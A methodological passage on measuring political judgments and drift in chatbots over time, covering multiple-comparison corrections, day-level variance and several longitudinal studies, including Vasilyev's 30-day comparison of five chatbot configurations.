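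The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. The table of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 contains six comparisons, so the threshold becomes 0.05/6, or 0.0083. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true scores were equal. The p-values for the French social change (about 0.001) and the French economic change (about 0.003) are below the threshold. The English social change has a p-value of 0.018, which is too high to pass this correction or Holm's slightly more lenient version.

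The English change may still be real. A tester who had named it beforehand as the one comparison of interest would not have needed a correction. Someone who noticed it only after looking through all six can run both models again on that axis alone, at about 60 short requests per run, and test only the new data.

Weber and colleagues made ten comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two axes with five roles. They did not correct for multiple comparisons because they considered the study exploratory. A correction would make no difference here, since seven of the ten comparisons remain significant at the corrected threshold of 0.005.

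The number of comparisons is less obvious when a tester searches a time series for the date on which a model changed. Thirty daily scores can be split in 29 places, and the split that shows the biggest change will often look significant even if the scores vary only at random. The tester can avoid this problem by choosing the date of an outside event, such as a release, before looking at the scores.

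### Why runs from one day cannot measure drift

Runs made on one day share whatever is particular to that day, such as the model version behind a product name, the hidden instructions that the provider adds to each chat (the system prompt) and the state of the servers. The formula for prompts and runs therefore applies to days as well. With d days and n runs on each, the variance of the average is

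day variance / d + run variance / (dn)

Suppose the average score varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.3 and no trend, and single runs within a day vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. A hundred runs on one day have an apparent standard error of 0.05, but their standard error as an estimate of the long-term average is 0.30. Spreading the hundred runs evenly over ten days reduces it to 0.11.

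Comparing two single days is even riskier. With 100 runs on each day, the apparent standard error of the difference is 0.07, but differences between days have a standard deviation of 0.43. About three quarters of pairs of days would show a "significant" change, although the model in this example has no overall trend. Separating drift from daily fluctuation requires runs on several days in each period.

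### Thirty days of chatbot answers

For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) collected data from five chatbot configurations from 13 September to 12 October 2026: Mistral's Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Vasilyev used the ordinary chat websites, where the user controls neither the exact model version nor the system prompt.

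Twice a day, each chatbot scored 40 actions of US presidents from Barack Obama to Donald Trump's second term. It rated each action's long-term effect on the US population from −5 to +5. The chatbots also rated 15 hypothetical reforms, such as a larger House of Representatives, from 1 to 5. They gave a confidence rating and a short comment with each score. The study produced 16,500 judgments in all.

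In this task, the chatbots estimated the consequences of decisions, whereas a standard political questionnaire asks whether they agree with political principles. The scores therefore cannot be converted into a position on the Political Compass. All five configurations gave the actions of the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and those of both Trump administrations negative ones. That result depends on which actions were on the list, and Vasilyev had selected them with the help of Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested. The study is relevant here because it measured change over time.

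Both runs of a day used the same prompt in a fresh chat, one immediately after the other. The order of the items changed at random from one day to the next. Vasilyev measured the average absolute difference between two scores for the same item, with these results for the presidential actions:

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 for Claude and Gemini, 0.55 for Mistral |
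| Added when the runs are one day apart, with a new item order | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| Added between one day and 25 days apart | 0.06 to 0.14, more for Mistral |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88, but 0.38 for the two Opus settings |

Random variation alone produces a positive absolute difference, so the figures in the first row do not indicate drift. Drift would make the difference keep growing with the number of days.

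The jump after one day probably comes mostly from the new item order. The jump occurred in every configuration, and one more day of news can hardly change the assessment of a law passed years ago. But the order and the date always changed together, so the design cannot fully separate their effects. A tester could separate them by running two different orders on the same day and keeping another order fixed throughout the month.

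After that jump, most of the chatbots' scores changed slowly. For Gemini, Sonnet and both Opus settings, scores 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, less than the same-day difference between chatbots from different companies. Two different configurations gave the same action scores with opposite signs in only 4.3% of same-day comparisons.

### Three changes behind the chat window

The slow average drift obscures three abrupt changes in the services, which Vasilyev tested with permutation tests. A permutation test divides the days into two groups, calculates the difference between their averages, and then repeats the calculation many times with the days randomly reassigned to the groups. The p-value is the share of random reassignments that produce a difference at least as large as the original one.

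**Claude Sonnet 5.** Sonnet was asked every day for its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. It usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less important (3.41 instead of 3.67) and less contested. Its scores for the presidential actions barely changed. The comparison is fair because the days were grouped by the cutoff Sonnet gave, not by its scores. In the middle of the period, Sonnet answered January again for one day, and its comment length and ratings of how contested the reforms were also returned to their usual levels. Vasilyev concludes that the provider probably served a different model or configuration under the same name.

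Mistral's website renamed its incognito mode on 27 September, and the separate Think option disappeared a day later. Mistral was moving accounts to a new system in stages. The average absolute action score fell from 3.20 to 2.50, confidence dropped by about one point, and comments became roughly three times as long. The difference between two runs on the same day also fell, from 0.66 to 0.46 points. Mistral's figure of 0.55 in the table is therefore an average over two systems and isn't representative of either one.

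On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers at both effort settings. The share of zero scores, normally at most 2.5%, rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at the other. The episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The change was visible only in the judgments. The published system prompt was the same, the model reported its usual knowledge cutoff, and the comments were as long as before.

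The evidence is strongest for the Mistral change. The change coincides with a visible change to the website, and for five of the eight quantities Vasilyev examined, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch do not overlap. The Opus episode is less certain, because Vasilyev found the five days by looking at the data. To compensate, the test compares all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all later days, and 11 of 12 quantities still differ at the 5% level. But the test shuffles single days, which assumes that neighbouring days are no more alike than distant ones. That is doubtful for a service that changes in episodes. A stricter test would keep the days in sequence and only shift the starting point of the "before" period. With 30 days there are only 30 such shifts, so the p-value could not fall below 0.033.

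The Opus episode is the most troubling of the three for someone running a political test. A hundred runs on 15 September would have produced similar scores, but those scores would have reflected a state that lasted a few days. A second test in October would then have suggested that the model had become more opinionated.

### Drift and steps over several months

The idea that a model can change while keeping the same name dates from the early days of ChatGPT. Vasilyev notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found substantial changes in behaviour. Comparing two dates can show that a model changed, but not whether it changed gradually or all at once.

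Nogueira and colleagues followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks in *Changing Tunes* (2026). Every week they asked the same 200 questions on 12 political topics, derived from real regulatory changes. The answers stayed largely neutral but drifted to the right. The shift was small overall but larger for some topics and models, and it often coincided with the release of a new version.

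If most of the movement happens when new versions are released, "drift" is misleading, because users are switching between models that are each fairly stable. The models also hedged more over time. For a model that starts slightly left of centre, more cautious answers alone could produce a small shift to the right, much as milder answers moved GPT-4 towards the centre of the compass. Scoring hedged answers separately would help distinguish caution from a change of position.

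The largest data set covers the 2024 US election campaign. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November. This produced over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The researchers spent about $33,500, not counting free credits from OpenAI and Google.

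To compare such varied answers, they converted each one into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's answer was from the average answer to the same question over the whole period. This distance reflects any kind of change and doesn't indicate political direction, so an answer that moves to the left can produce the same distance as one that only becomes more polite.

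Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and abrupt steps. Three steps stood out in models without internet access, on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October. The last one affected only GPT-4o and occurred because the researchers had requested the model by its general name, which OpenAI switched from the May snapshot to the August one. Requesting a dated snapshot would have prevented this step.

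The step on 3 September is harder to explain. It appeared in several GPT and Claude models at once, even though the researchers had requested two of the Claude models by dated snapshot. Before that date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to forecast the vote by gender with "It's not possible to accurately predict". Afterwards it still declined, but typically began with an apology. The change was tiny but persisted across many questions.

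Two competing companies are unlikely to have updated their models on the same day by coincidence. A change in the researchers' query software is at least as plausible, especially as the study's Perplexity model also switched to another version on 3 September. Cen and colleagues leave the cause open. Their procedure probably did produce what looked like another sudden change in mid-October, when more answers from the internet-connected GPT-4o hit the length limit and were cut off.

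A reference model can expose errors in the testing pipeline. The tester runs an open-weight model on their own machine, with unchanged files and software, and sends it every question through the same pipeline as the commercial model. If the commercial model's score changes by −0.6 points and the reference model's by −0.4, the pipeline probably caused most of the change, and only about −0.2 points can be attributed to the commercial model. The uncertainty in that difference includes the uncertainty in both changes. The reference model cannot reveal problems on the provider's servers.

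### When a snapshot disappears

Researchers can rely on a dated snapshot for comparisons only while the provider offers it. Once it is withdrawn, nobody can interleave its runs with those of a newer model or try a different prompt on it. Other researchers can still recalculate scores and intervals from stored answers, but they cannot find out how the model would have responded to other questions. Even with a complete archive of the 2023 ChatGPT study, for instance, they could not tell what the model would have answered if the Republican had been named first.

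Chatbots that are available only under a product name have this problem from the start. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026), Metaxa and Engler therefore argue that researchers should collect answers continuously instead of running occasional audits. Their system, AI Watchman, asks about hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, it recorded more refusals from GPT-5 on prompts about abortion. A week later the rate was back to normal. A monthly test could easily have missed the increase. Metaxa and Engler stress that the timing does not prove a connection with the debate.

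Frequent monitoring also increases the number of comparisons. If a tester checked 200 topics every week for changes at the 5% level, about ten would be flagged by chance each week. Repeating the flagged questions over the following days filters out most chance findings, but it also discards real changes that last only a short time. Repeating them on the same day can reduce this loss, but it confirms only that the model differed on that day.

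When a provider announces that it will retire a snapshot, the tester can run the old and new versions side by side while both are still available. By doing this at each replacement, the tester can add the measured changes into a longer series, but the uncertainty grows with each step. With independent runs for each comparison and a standard error of 0.2 points per step, the total change over four replacements has a standard error of √4 × 0.2, or 0.4 points. Open-weight models don't need this chain of comparisons, because anyone who keeps the files and the software can run the old version again years later.
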